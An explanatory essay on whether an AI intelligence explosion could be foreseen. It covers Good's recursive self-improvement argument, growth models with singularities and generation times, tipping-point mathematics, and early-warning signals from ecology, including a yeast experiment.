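# Tipping points in AI development and whether an intelligence explosion can be foreseen

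## What an intelligence explosion is and what it would mean to foresee one

An intelligence explosion is a runaway speed-up of AI progress, caused by AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. The idea dates from the mid-twentieth century but remained a thought experiment for decades because no machine could do such research. AI companies now hand a growing share of their research to their own models, so economists, philosophers and AI researchers have begun to ask seriously whether an explosion is coming and whether anyone would see it in time. The answer depends on what "intelligence explosion" means, and people who use the term define it differently.

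### Good's argument

Early computer scientists expected machines to overtake people quickly once they could think at all. Alan Turing expected this in 1951, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early writing on the subject. The mathematician I. J. Good described how it could happen. In an early version, Good (1962) imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the money, they could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for a little more, a baby Newton. They could then educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

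Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, left out the lizard and gave the argument the form that people still quote. In steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
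4. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

The machines in step 3 include ones better than their designer. People design the first ultraintelligent machine, so a machine that is better at design than people should be able to design one better than itself. Good left the repetition in step 4 implicit. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord makes it explicit in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), where he describes a first AI that creates a second, which creates a third, and so on.

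One weakness is the comparison with "any man". Thousands of people design an AI system, using tools and knowledge that civilisation has accumulated, so a machine that outperforms every individual might still do worse than all of them together. The usual reply is that software is easy to copy. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by 22 researchers from universities, institutes and AI companies, considers AI systems that reach expert level at research and cost about as much to run as today's systems. It estimates that one leading developer's computing power could then sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ.

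Step 4 is shakier. Good thought that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, dispute that certainty. Ideas may become harder to find as the easy ones run out, or the loop may have to wait for something that intelligence alone does not supply, such as computing power or data. The loop could even run forever without causing an explosion. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 percent better, the successor designs one that is 5 percent better than itself, and the gains keep halving. Every machine improves on its designer, as Good said, but none is ever more than about 21 percent better than the first.

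Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*). Quotations of the passage often leave out this condition. It doesn't affect the argument for an explosion, but it matters for whether people would still have a say afterwards.

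### Recursive self-improvement and two meanings of "explosion"

Good's loop is now called recursive self-improvement. AI systems help to make better AI systems, which then contribute more. Cunningham and colleagues credit the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the phrase and complain that people use it inconsistently. On the loosest reading, almost any technology qualifies, since better tools help to make better tools. On a strict reading, which two authors at the AI company Anthropic recently proposed, a technology qualifies only if it has fully automated its own improvement. Ord uses the term broadly, to include cases where people still do nearly all the work and cases where the gains soon fade. The broad sense is convenient because it treats recursive self-improvement as something that already happens and leaves open whether it leads to an explosion.

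The loop could run through hardware as well as software, but software is faster. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can use an improved model in its own research almost immediately, whereas better chips typically require years of manufacturing and construction.

Two definitions of an intelligence explosion from September 2026 differ considerably. Chan and colleagues define it as an AI-driven acceleration that fits years of progress into months or less, as does the research institute GovAI in its summary *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* At ten times today's pace, a year's worth of AI progress would take about five weeks. Cunningham and colleagues define it as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. This happens in certain growth equations, whose curves climb so steeply that they reach infinity at a definite date. Ord is not sure that anyone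 in the field expects this to happen in reality. Researchers who use such equations typically assume that the model stops describing the world accurately before that date.

If automated researchers delivered five years of progress in six months and then stalled, that would be an intelligence explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition but not by Cunningham and colleagues'. Cunningham and colleagues also use a weaker term, self-sustaining acceleration, for AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power. Even a self-sustaining speedup of a few percent a year would qualify, though hardly anyone would call it an explosion.

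From here on, "intelligence explosion" means years of AI progress in months or less. Infinite progress, though useful in mathematics, is a poor target for a forecast because nobody could observe its arrival. The finite definition is still somewhat vague, and small changes in wording matter. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 53 percent of machine learning researchers thought an intelligence explosion at least 50 percent likely. The survey asked whether technological progress in general would become more than ten times faster in under five years. The figure therefore doesn't apply to an explosion in AI progress alone, since a respondent could expect one and still doubt that factories, clinical trials and power stations would keep up.

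### "Nonlinear" and "tipping point"

Discussions of an intelligence explosion often use "nonlinear" and "tipping point" as if they meant the same thing. A relation is nonlinear when the output does not rise in proportion to the input. For example, a car's braking distance is about four times as long at double the speed. A tipping point is a value of a slowly changing condition beyond which a system moves, by its own dynamics, to a very different state. For example, someone leaning back on the rear legs of a chair can drop forward safely until the chair passes a certain angle, beyond which gravity pulls it over backward.

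Braking distance increases nonlinearly with speed, but it has no tipping point and is easy to predict. So even if AI progress is nonlinear, that alone would not make an intelligence explosion unforeseeable. Prediction becomes hard when nobody knows the shape of the curve, or when the system has a tipping point and nobody has measured where it is. A feedback loop in AI research might produce steep but smooth growth, with no tipping point.

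### Three claims in one

The popular picture treats the two ideas as one and usually adds a third. Hastings-Woodhouse, writing for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with risks from AI, describes AI systems approaching a critical threshold. In this account, a trigger at a discrete point would set off very rapid growth, and humanity could cross the threshold without realising it. Films and casual talk add that the machine becomes self-aware at that moment. The popular picture therefore makes three claims: AI progress has a threshold (the threshold claim), crossing it makes AI self-aware (the self-awareness claim), and crossing it starts an intelligence explosion (the explosion claim).

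As worded, the self-awareness claim and the explosion claim both presuppose a threshold. Without the word "crossing", the three claims can be true or false in any combination. Models might cross a threshold by suddenly gaining the ability to run long research projects alone, but no explosion would follow if progress then stalled for lack of computing power. An explosion might also build up without a threshold. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who considers runaway self-improvement possible but thinks it more likely that AI will gradually become useful for AI research. That gradual improvement could still accelerate until years of progress happened in months.

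"Self-aware" has at least two meanings: having usable knowledge of what one is and of one's circumstances, or having subjective experience. The mechanism that Chan and colleagues describe involves neither. In their account, AI systems get better and faster at research, which enlarges the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better systems, which enlarge it again. This loop depends only on research ability, which a system could have without being conscious and a conscious system could lack. Hastings-Woodhouse sets consciousness aside as a question of words because the concern is about what systems can do. That is a fair defence of the explosion claim, but it doesn't settle the self-awareness claim, which is a separate question with separate evidence.

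### Whether, when and how far

Foreseeing an intelligence explosion can mean foreseeing that it will happen, when it will happen, or how far it will go. These are separate predictions, as Good's record shows. He was sure that an ultraintelligent machine would lead to an explosion, and he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. No one did, so he was wrong about the date, but this does not affect his argument that an explosion would follow.

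For an intelligence explosion to happen, a gain in AI ability has to raise research output by enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of the next gain. To predict when one would happen, a forecaster also has to know how far AI has already come and how long each cycle of this feedback loop takes, and has to guess what people will decide, since a company can pause a training run and a government can restrict one.

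How far the process goes depends on its ceiling, and early growth gives almost no evidence of where that ceiling is. Ord compares this with exponential growth, which often turns out to be the first part of an S-shaped curve that flattens at a finite height. The term in the equation that causes the flattening starts out very small, so two processes whose ceilings differ by a factor of a thousand can look the same at the start. He adds that an explosive curve might hold for only a short time and still span an enormous range of capabilities. A forecaster could therefore correctly predict an intelligence explosion and the year it happens, but be wrong by several orders of magnitude about how far it goes.

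Chan and colleagues divide the unknowns in much the same way, into the likelihood, onset and consequences of an explosion. Detecting the onset is less ambitious than predicting its date, because the explosion has by then begun. An observer would watch for signs such as the fraction of research contributions that come from AI systems, or how quickly algorithms become more efficient. Much of that information exists only inside the companies. Reporting delays would also matter more than usual. If progress were ten times as fast as it is today, a report that took five weeks to reach an outsider would be out of date by about as much progress as we now see in a year.

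### Two yardsticks and the present state of automation

Two measures of AI progress are in wide use. The non-profit METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system can complete at a stated success rate, most often 50 percent. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, however long the system itself takes, so a system with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The research organisation Epoch AI computes the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for each AI model based on results from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. The index allows comparison of models that took different tests, but a point on it does not translate directly into hours saved or discoveries made. Cunningham and colleagues use the index in their estimates and warn that both measures have flaws.

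AI laboratories report that their systems already do a good deal of AI research. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that AI systems' share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of its research and development work that AI systems complete with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. According to GovAI, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. Google reports using AI, to varying degrees, in almost all work that involves writing code, technical design or coming up with research ideas. However, OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks from the company's own research that experienced people can solve in hours or days. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at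 Georgetown University, reports that some observers see the early stages of Good's loop in this kind of evidence, while others see ordinary tools, comparable to the move from machine code to modern programming languages. The companies' self-reported percentages fit either view because they measure how much work AI does, but not how much that work contributes to progress or how much sooner the next model arrives as a result.

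## How a feedback loop can turn steady growth into runaway growth

The feedback loop can fade, keep a steady pace or run away, depending on how strongly each gain in AI ability speeds up further progress. Most researchers who model the loop start from one short equation, which leaves out a great deal but shows fairly clearly what a forecaster would have to know.

### The standard model

Let A stand for an AI system's capability. In the models that Ord reviews, A typically grows at the rate

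dA/dt = k × A^r

The left-hand side is the speed of progress at a given moment, measured as the rise in A per year. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r determines how much existing capability speeds up further progress. If r is exactly 1, doubling A doubles the speed of progress, so A grows by the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth. If r is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the speed, so the percentage growth rate falls as A rises. If r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed, so the percentage growth rate keeps rising.

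If k is 0.5 a year and A starts at 1, progress begins at the same speed whatever the value of r, because 1 raised to any power is 1.

| r | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| 1.5 | 1.78 | 4 | 16 | infinite |

The last entry is a finite-time singularity, meaning that A becomes infinite in the model by a definite date. With r = 1.5, the first doubling of A takes about 14 months, the second 10, the third 7 and the fourth 5. Each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into four years.

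In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Moravec (2003) found that any exponent r above 1 produces a singularity, but that it comes later the closer r is to 1. With k at 0.5 a year, the singularity is 20 years away if r is 1.1 and 200 years away if r is 1.01.

A forecaster would struggle to tell these curves apart early on. The table's first column of results shows that after a year the fastest curve is only 14 percent above the slowest, and measures of AI capability are rough. In practice the task is even harder, because the table assumes that k is known, while a forecaster has to estimate it from the data. Suppose that an observer measures A at 1 today and at 1.78 a year later. Both measurements fit an r of 0.5 with a k of 0.67, an r of 1 with a k of 0.58, and an r of 1.5 with a k of 0.5. Between the two measurements, these three curves never differ by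 more than about 4 percent. By year three they have reached 4, 5.6 and 16.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) modelled computers that speed up their own improvement. He remarked that part of the growth curve "might be mistaken for exponential" although it was heading for a singularity.

### Where the exponent comes from

Since a short run of data says so little about r, researchers also try to work it out from its causes. The usual starting point is a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology:

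dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for how productive they are. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures crowding. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's efforts, so doubling their number less than doubles what they achieve. The exponent β, which is above 0, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

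If the number of researchers stays fixed, the speed of progress depends on A^(1−β). That exponent is below 1, so percentage growth fades. Jones proposed that technology had grown steadily because better technology allowed the population, and with it the supply of researchers, to keep growing.

AI could supply researchers much faster. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, and let A be their computational efficiency, meaning how much research labour they provide per unit of computing power. With an amount C of computing power, the AI labour force is C × A. Putting this in place of L gives

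dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this is the standard model again, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra researchers add more to progress, after accounting for crowding, than the growing difficulty of ideas takes away.

Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 0.7. Doubling efficiency doubles the AI labour force, but because of crowding, its contribution rises only by a factor of about 1.62. If β is 0.5 (r = 1.2), further progress becomes 1.41 times as hard, so the percentage growth rate rises by 15 percent. If β is 0.9 (r = 0.8), further progress becomes 1.87 times as hard, so the growth rate falls by 13 percent.

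The exponents in these equations are elasticities, which give the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent. With r at 1.2, a system that is 1 percent more capable makes progress about 1.2 percent faster. Cunningham and colleagues use elasticities to break a complicated loop into links that researchers might measure separately. They multiply the elasticities along each loop, then add up the loops. In the AI version of Jones's model, technology affects further progress directly with an elasticity of 1 − β. It also acts through labour, because 1 percent more efficiency means 1 percent more AI labour, which increases progress by λ percent. Adding the two effects gives 1 + λ − β, as before.

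Because the steps in the loop through labour multiply together, a bottleneck in one step weakens the whole loop in proportion. If AI researchers have to wait for the computing power their experiments need, for example, extra labour achieves less. The direct effect is also too weak to help much. Cunningham and colleagues report that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the elasticity without any help from AI is well below 1, so steady growth in those industries has required more and more research effort. For progress in AI to accelerate by itself, AI labour has to make up the whole difference between the direct effect and 1.

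These models do contain a threshold. Self-amplification begins when the gains that AI feeds back into research outpace the rate at which research is getting harder, however intelligent the system is at that point. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a 2026 preprint, makes this point using a "reproduction number" that compares the two. A mediocre system could cross the threshold in a field with many easy discoveries left, but even a brilliant one could fail to if earlier researchers had already made them.

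### What a single number leaves out

The derivation's simple result depends on treating A as efficiency. Ord points out that this makes it a model of a labour explosion, in which the number of AI researchers rises sharply but none of them gets any smarter. He suggests the model may understate what could happen, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, questions whether only the total amount of research labour matters. If it did, some number of first-year computer science students would be able to do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so his model separates improvements in efficiency from improvements in capability. Efficiency is how much research output a unit of computing power yields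 on the tasks that AI can do, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do.

In this model, self-sustaining acceleration requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. With half of all tasks automated, even unlimited efficiency would raise research output only about sixfold, given Tadepalli's value for how well extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. If only capability improves, AI systems can do more kinds of work, but the same computing power has to be divided among them.

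Tadepalli's argument seems right to me as a criticism of the simplest model, though it adds a second condition to the simple one rather than overturning it. His efficiency condition requires a ratio to exceed 1. In the simplest case that ratio is λ/β, which exceeds 1 exactly when the exponent 1 + λ − β does. Both quantities are called r in the literature, but their values differ. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, the exponent is 1.2 and the ratio is 1.4, so readers comparing published estimates need to check which one r refers to.

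### Faster than exponential, without a singularity

Ord is mainly concerned with a different assumption, that the speed of progress is a power of A. He replaces k × A^r with an unspecified positive function f(A) and asks when the result reaches infinity.

The test is simple. If progress has speed f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

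T = ∫ dA / f(A)

A reaches infinity at time T if the total is finite. If the total is infinite, A may still grow without limit, but not in a finite time. In the example with r = 1.5, the total is four years. With r = 1, every doubling takes the same 17 months, so the total is infinite.

In the standard model, every curve that outpaces all exponentials has a singularity. Ord shows that this holds for power laws but not in general. In his counterexample, f(A) = A log(A), the percentage growth rate is log(A), which rises by the same amount each time A doubles. Successive doublings therefore take times roughly in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These times shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so the curve never reaches infinity in a finite time.

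Growth is still very fast without the singularity. Moravec examined a close relative of this function, in which x grows at the rate x(1 + log(x)). Starting from 1, x grows as an exponential of an exponential and increases about 190-million-fold in three units of time. Squaring the factor that contains the logarithm brings the singularity back.

A real process could grow at a rate proportional to A log(A). Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of that number because they learn a little from one another. The total then grows at this rate. But Ord concedes that the zone between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow in models of this kind, and that a little crowding or extra difficulty in finding ideas would easily push growth out of it. He would treat this possibility as minor if improvement were continuous.

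### The time it takes to go round the loop

AI research moves in steps. A developer trains a model, uses it for research and later trains a better one. A continuous equation approximates this process. In the preprint *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025), for instance, the equation is the limit as the interval between updates shrinks to zero. Ord asks what happens when the interval doesn't shrink.

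If A in the example with r = 1.5 improves only once a year, by 0.5 × A^1.5, it goes from 1 to 1.5, 2.4, 4.3 and 8.8 over four years. The continuous version reaches 16 at year three and infinity at year four. The yearly version still grows explosively, reaching about 25 million by year ten, but it never becomes infinite, because any given date comes after a finite number of steps and each step adds a finite amount. This is true however steeply f rises.

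Ord calls the time that one turn of the loop takes its generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. He proves that a stepwise process has a singularity if it meets two conditions, and only then:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many turns fit into a finite period. He calls this the Zeno condition.
2. The gains from all the turns add up to infinity.

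The first condition is much harder to meet. The generation time must shrink fast enough for the total time to be finite, and approaching zero doesn't guarantee that. If the nth turn takes 1/n years, for example, the total time is infinite, so there can be no singularity however fast A grows with each turn. If the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 years instead, the total time is finite, and a singularity follows even if the nth turn adds only 1/n to A.

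An old argument for a singularity is based on shrinking generation times. In Ord's simplified version, AI systems do the research that makes computers faster, and they run on those computers. Each doubling of computer speed makes the researchers twice as fast, which halves the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the second takes 1 year, the third takes half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings therefore take a total of 4 years.

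The argument comes from Solomonoff (1985), a pioneer of machine learning, whose calculation in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* also included money. He assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years while people do the research, and every two years once an equally large community of artificial researchers has joined them. Spending on new machines adds artificial researchers, and the same money adds more of them as computing gets cheaper. If a year's spending would initially buy machines equal to the whole human community of computer scientists, his equations reach infinity in roughly five years. With a tenth of the money they take 11 years, and with a hundredth a little over 21, so a hundredfold cut in the budget makes the singularity take less than five times as long to arrive.

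Moravec later relaxed the assumptions about computer speed. If computers produce the world's knowledge and total computing power rises in proportion to it, growth is exponential. If computing power instead rises with the square of knowledge, there is a singularity.

All these models depend on the loop continuing to get shorter, and Ord doubts that it can. Faster chips have taken ever more labour and capital to develop, and factories need time to make them. Software seems more promising, because an AI system might speed up the training of its successor, which would speed up the training of the next, but Ord expects the training time to reach a minimum.

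Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time, which is how long A takes to double. In the yearly example above, A's average doubling time falls from 20 months in the first year to about seven weeks in the tenth, but the generation time is still one year. A doubling time that heads towards zero therefore doesn't prove that a singularity is coming.

### How an explosion might slow down

Some feedback loops are already very short. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that connects it to tools and organises its work, in seconds. Ord contrasts this with the months it takes to design better pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) and the decades to develop a new chip-making technology. But the scaffold is a small part of what makes a system good at research. An agent that kept rewriting it without changing the underlying model would probably soon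 run out of improvements.

So Ord thinks that generation times would fall a long way and then stop falling. If each turn of the loop keeps multiplying A by a constant factor, an explosion would have four phases, which he numbers from zero:

0. People do the research, and A grows exponentially at a human pace.
1. AI takes over more of the research. The generation time falls towards machine speed, and the growth rate rises.
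2. The generation time reaches its floor. A is exponential again, but at a far higher rate.
3. A approaches a ceiling and levels off, so that the whole curve turns out to be S-shaped.

Growth is faster than exponential only in phase 1, while the turns are still getting shorter. As an invented example, suppose that each turn makes A 50 percent larger, that the first turn takes a year and that each later turn takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Without a floor, there is a singularity after ten years. If no turn can take less than a month, the process reaches this floor after about 9.2 years, when A has risen about 17,000-fold. The floor prevents the singularity, but A still grows about 130-fold a year from then on.

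The ceiling in phase 3 may be lower than the highest possible intelligence. Ord lists several limits that might be reached first, such as the best that silicon chips or neural networks can achieve, or a shortage of training data on subjects that people rarely write about. A flaw in the starting system might also halt the process early. Two explosions could therefore end at quite different levels of intelligence.

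Progress can also become dangerously fast without a change in the shape of the curve. Suppose AI made AI research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration. Each year would then bring a decade of progress at the old pace. This would count as an intelligence explosion, even though it isn't self-sustaining and involves no singularity. In the standard model with r = 1, it amounts to raising k from 0.5 to 5 a year, so that A reaches 148 after one year instead of 1.65. Ord thinks that such a speed-up would already bring many of the dangers. AI capabilities might outpace safety research and society's ability to respond, and a developer with a lead of a few months might become impossible to catch.

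### What measured returns can settle

Ord argues that measuring whether the elasticity is above 1 can neither confirm nor exclude a singularity, because the integral test depends on the returns at every level of A, however high.

Past measurements of r can mislead in both directions. Suppose that progress follows the curve with r = 1.5 until A reaches 1,000, which takes a little under 3.9 years, and that r is 1 from then on. All measurements before that point would match a process on course for infinity at year four, but no singularity would occur. Conversely, r could be 0.5 throughout the period of measurement and then rise to 1.5 permanently. Progress would look as if it were fading during that period, but a singularity would follow. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that elasticities can change, so a self-sustaining acceleration at one time may turn out to be only a growth spurt.

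Rising growth rates don't prove that a singularity is coming either. Ord imagines a measure of AI capability, A, that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after that. In the standard model, such growth must end in a singularity. But if the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, A would never reach infinity, although it would increase at least 300-fold in a year.

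Ord still counts an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and an elasticity below 1 as some evidence against one. He would also look at how the elasticity is changing, and at how quickly and how far the generation time can fall. His result only rules out being certain about a curve's infinite future from a finite stretch of it, unless we assume the shape of the rest.

Forecasting an intelligence explosion in the finite sense doesn't require that kind of certainty. To estimate when A will reach some chosen level, a forecaster can use the same integral and stop at that level, so returns beyond it don't matter. The estimate is also much less sensitive to small errors in r than the date of a singularity is. With k at 0.5 a year, an r of 1.05 gives a singularity after 40 years and an r of 0.95 gives none at all, but A grows sixteenfold in 5.2 years in the first case and 5.9 years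 in the second.

The forecast is still difficult because there are no data yet for the range that matters, so the forecaster has to assume that returns will hold up across it. That assumption is much riskier for a millionfold gain than for a sixteenfold one, so the largest explosions remain the hardest to predict.

Solomonoff likewise didn't take the singularity in his own equations literally, remarking that "infinity is a bit high". In the case where the equations reached infinity after 11 years, he predicted only that the scientific community, including machines, would grow at least 100-fold in that time.

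A forecast like that still depends on how long the loop takes, which developers can observe directly. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later training stage in which a model practises on tasks with checkable answers.

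## Sudden jumps and whether they give warning

In the standard model, growth speeds up continuously, and a forecaster who knew the constants could predict its whole course. Popular accounts instead describe a critical threshold, where hardly anything happens for a long time and then one small extra push moves the system into a different state. Mathematicians and ecologists have studied jumps of this kind for decades, mostly in lakes, fish stocks and the climate, and have found that some give measurable warning. Whether an intelligence explosion would do so depends on what kind of jump it is, if it is a jump at all.

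### A tipping point in one equation

The commonest mathematical tipping point is the fold bifurcation, where a stable state meets an unstable one and both vanish. One short equation is enough to show it:

dX/dt = F − X + X²

X is the state of the system, and F is an outside push that rises slowly. The term −X pulls the system back towards zero, while X² is a feedback that drives it upwards. The feedback is weaker than the pull when X is small, but becomes stronger once X exceeds 1.

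If F is 0, the system has two equilibria. X = 0 is stable because the pull undoes any small nudge. The pull and the feedback also balance at X = 1, but this equilibrium is unstable. It is the point of no return, because the system slides back to 0 if X is just below 1 and runs away if X is just above 1.

As F rises, the two states move towards each other. Setting dX/dt to zero gives X = (1 ± √(1 − 4F))/2, where the minus sign gives the stable state. A small disturbance around the stable state shrinks at the rate √(1 − 4F). The recovery time, in which the disturbance shrinks to about 37 percent of its original size, is therefore 1/√(1 − 4F).

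| F | Stable state | Unstable state | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.21 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| 0.24 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 5 |
| 0.2475 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | infinite |

The two states merge at F = 0.25, and for any larger F the system has no steady state. The level of X gives little warning of this, rising only from 0 to 0.4 as F goes 96 percent of the way to the fold. The recovery time is more informative because it increases fivefold over the same range, though much of that increase comes late.

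Beyond the fold, F equals 0.25 + μ, where μ is the excess push, and the equation becomes dX/dt = μ + (X − 0.5)². Near X = 0.5 the squared term almost disappears, so X grows at a rate of about μ. Moving from far below 0.5 to far above it takes π/√μ time units. With μ at 0.01, a system that starts from X = 0 takes 27.5 time units to reach 1, another 1.9 to reach 10 and 0.1 more to reach infinity.

During the long quiet stretch, an observer would see slow change and might well conclude that the system was still safe, although it had already passed the tipping point. There is still time to act during this stretch, because the system returns to rest if F drops back to 0.24 while X is below 0.6. A smaller overshoot leaves more time. If μ is a hundred times smaller, the passage takes ten times as long.

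### The same equation applied to AI

A preprint posted in June 2026, *A Unified Framework for Single- and Double-Fold Tipping* (2026), uses a more general version of this equation as an analogy for an AI singularity. It has not been through peer review. Its equation is

dX/dt = F − aX(1 − pX)(1 − qX)

Multiplied out, the right-hand side is F − aX + a(p + q)X² − apqX³. X stands for an idealised level of AI capability, and each term has an interpretation:

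- F is the outside push from growing computing power, data, deployment and investment.
- −aX stands for the constraints and difficulties that hold AI back.
- The squared term is self-amplification. For example, larger models lead to wider deployment, which generates more data and more incentive to scale up further.
- The cubed term is saturation, which might come from energy shortages, hardware bottlenecks, diminishing returns or regulation.

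With a and p at 1 and q at 0, this is the equation of the worked example. X then reaches infinity at a definite date, as it does in the standard model when r is above 1. The preprint's main finding is that X reaches infinity only because the simplified equation sets q to 0. If q is above 0, however small, X still jumps, but the cubed term eventually outweighs the others and X settles at a finite level near 1/q.

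A small q can still produce a long stretch of growth that looks exactly like a runaway. With a and p at 1 and q at 0.01, the fold moves only from 0.25 to about 0.249, and X stops near 100. With q at 0.001, the fold hardly moves, and X stops near 1,000. A forecaster who observed the approach to the fold would therefore learn almost nothing about where X will stop.

The preprint's simulations also show the delay after the fold. In one without saturation, the push rises steadily and crosses the fold at about time 270. X then keeps rising slowly, and with that run's values it should reach infinity roughly 44 time units after the crossing.

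None of this shows where a threshold for AI would lie. In the preprint's earlier use of the model, X was a disturbance in temperature. X now represents AI capability, but the preprint states that it is not an "empirically calibrated AI metric" and does not derive the equation from how AI systems work. It also treats the AI singularity as a template for thinking rather than a prediction. The infinity in the mathematics depends on the assumption that improvement is continuous. Ord showed that if improvement happens in steps, the time between generations must fall rapidly towards zero to produce the same result.

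A more basic doubt concerns the term −aX, without which the equation would have no resting state and no fold. Taken literally, the term means that capability shrinks without a continued push, and decays to zero when F is 0. But trained models don't lose their abilities when investment stops. Difficulties in research slow further gains without undoing earlier ones, as in Jones's model. It is hard to say what would cause the decay that the preprint's fold depends on.

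### Slow recovery as a warning sign

As a system approaches a fold, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances, an effect called critical slowing down. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reviewed the case for using it as a warning sign. Mathematicians can prove that it happens in any continuous model that approaches a fold, and in the models researchers have analysed, it usually starts well before the fold. An observer can look for it without knowing the mechanism or where the threshold is, which makes it attractive for systems that nobody fully understands.

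The direct test is to disturb the system slightly and time its recovery. That is impractical for an ocean or a national economy, but small shocks hit such systems all the time, and their effects appear in the data. Scheffer and colleagues describe two main signals. The first is rising autocorrelation, which means that each measurement resembles the previous one more closely, because a system that recovers more slowly keeps more of its earlier state. The second is rising variance. Fluctuations get larger because the effects of old shocks have not faded when new ones arrive, so they add up.

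Both signals follow from a simple model. Let y be the distance from the resting state, measured at regular intervals. If a random shock arrives in each interval, then

next y = α × y + shock

where α is e^(−recovery rate × interval). α is also the autocorrelation between one measurement and the next. If the shocks have variance σ², the variance of y is σ²/(1 − α²). As the recovery rate falls to zero, α approaches 1 and the variance grows without limit. In the worked example, with one measurement per time unit, moving F from 0 to 0.24 raises the autocorrelation from 0.37 to 0.82 and multiplies the variance by 2.6.

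The review gives examples from several fields. Autocorrelation rose before each of eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past, and the variance of one recording of brain activity rose minutes before an epileptic seizure. These examples are encouraging, but people picked the records because a jump followed, so we can't tell from them how often the same signals appear without a jump.

### A test with yeast

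Researchers can avoid that problem in a laboratory by finding the tipping point first. Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) did this with budding yeast in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*. The cells feed on sucrose, which they break down outside their walls, so each cell also gets sugar that its neighbours have broken down. Yeast therefore grows about 40 percent faster per cell at medium densities than at low ones. This cooperation creates the feedback needed for a fold.

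Every day, Dai and colleagues moved a small fraction of each population into fresh sugar solution. A dilution factor of 750 means that one cell in 750 was moved, so a higher factor amounts to a higher death rate. The team started populations at many different densities. At moderate dilution, populations above a critical density settled at a stable level, while sparser ones died out. The team repeated this at eight dilution factors and found that as the factor increased, the stable level fell and the critical density rose until the two met. Above a factor of roughly 1,600, every population collapsed.

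They then let populations settle at various fixed dilution factors and tracked at least 46 replicate populations at each for five days. Closer to the fold, the size of the fluctuations relative to the average density rose more than fourfold, with the increase becoming substantial at a dilution factor of around 1,000. The time over which fluctuations stayed correlated grew from under two days to more than a week. The fluctuations did not become more lopsided, which had been proposed as a third signal. In a separate test, a one-day dose of salt killed off populations at higher dilution factors, but those at low factors recovered.

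This is good evidence that the theory works in a living system with a known fold, but weaker evidence that anyone could use it as a warning outside the lab. Five days of data were enough because the team had dozens of copies of the same population. With only one copy, they would have needed a long record. They had also mapped the fold in advance, so they knew what the signals meant.

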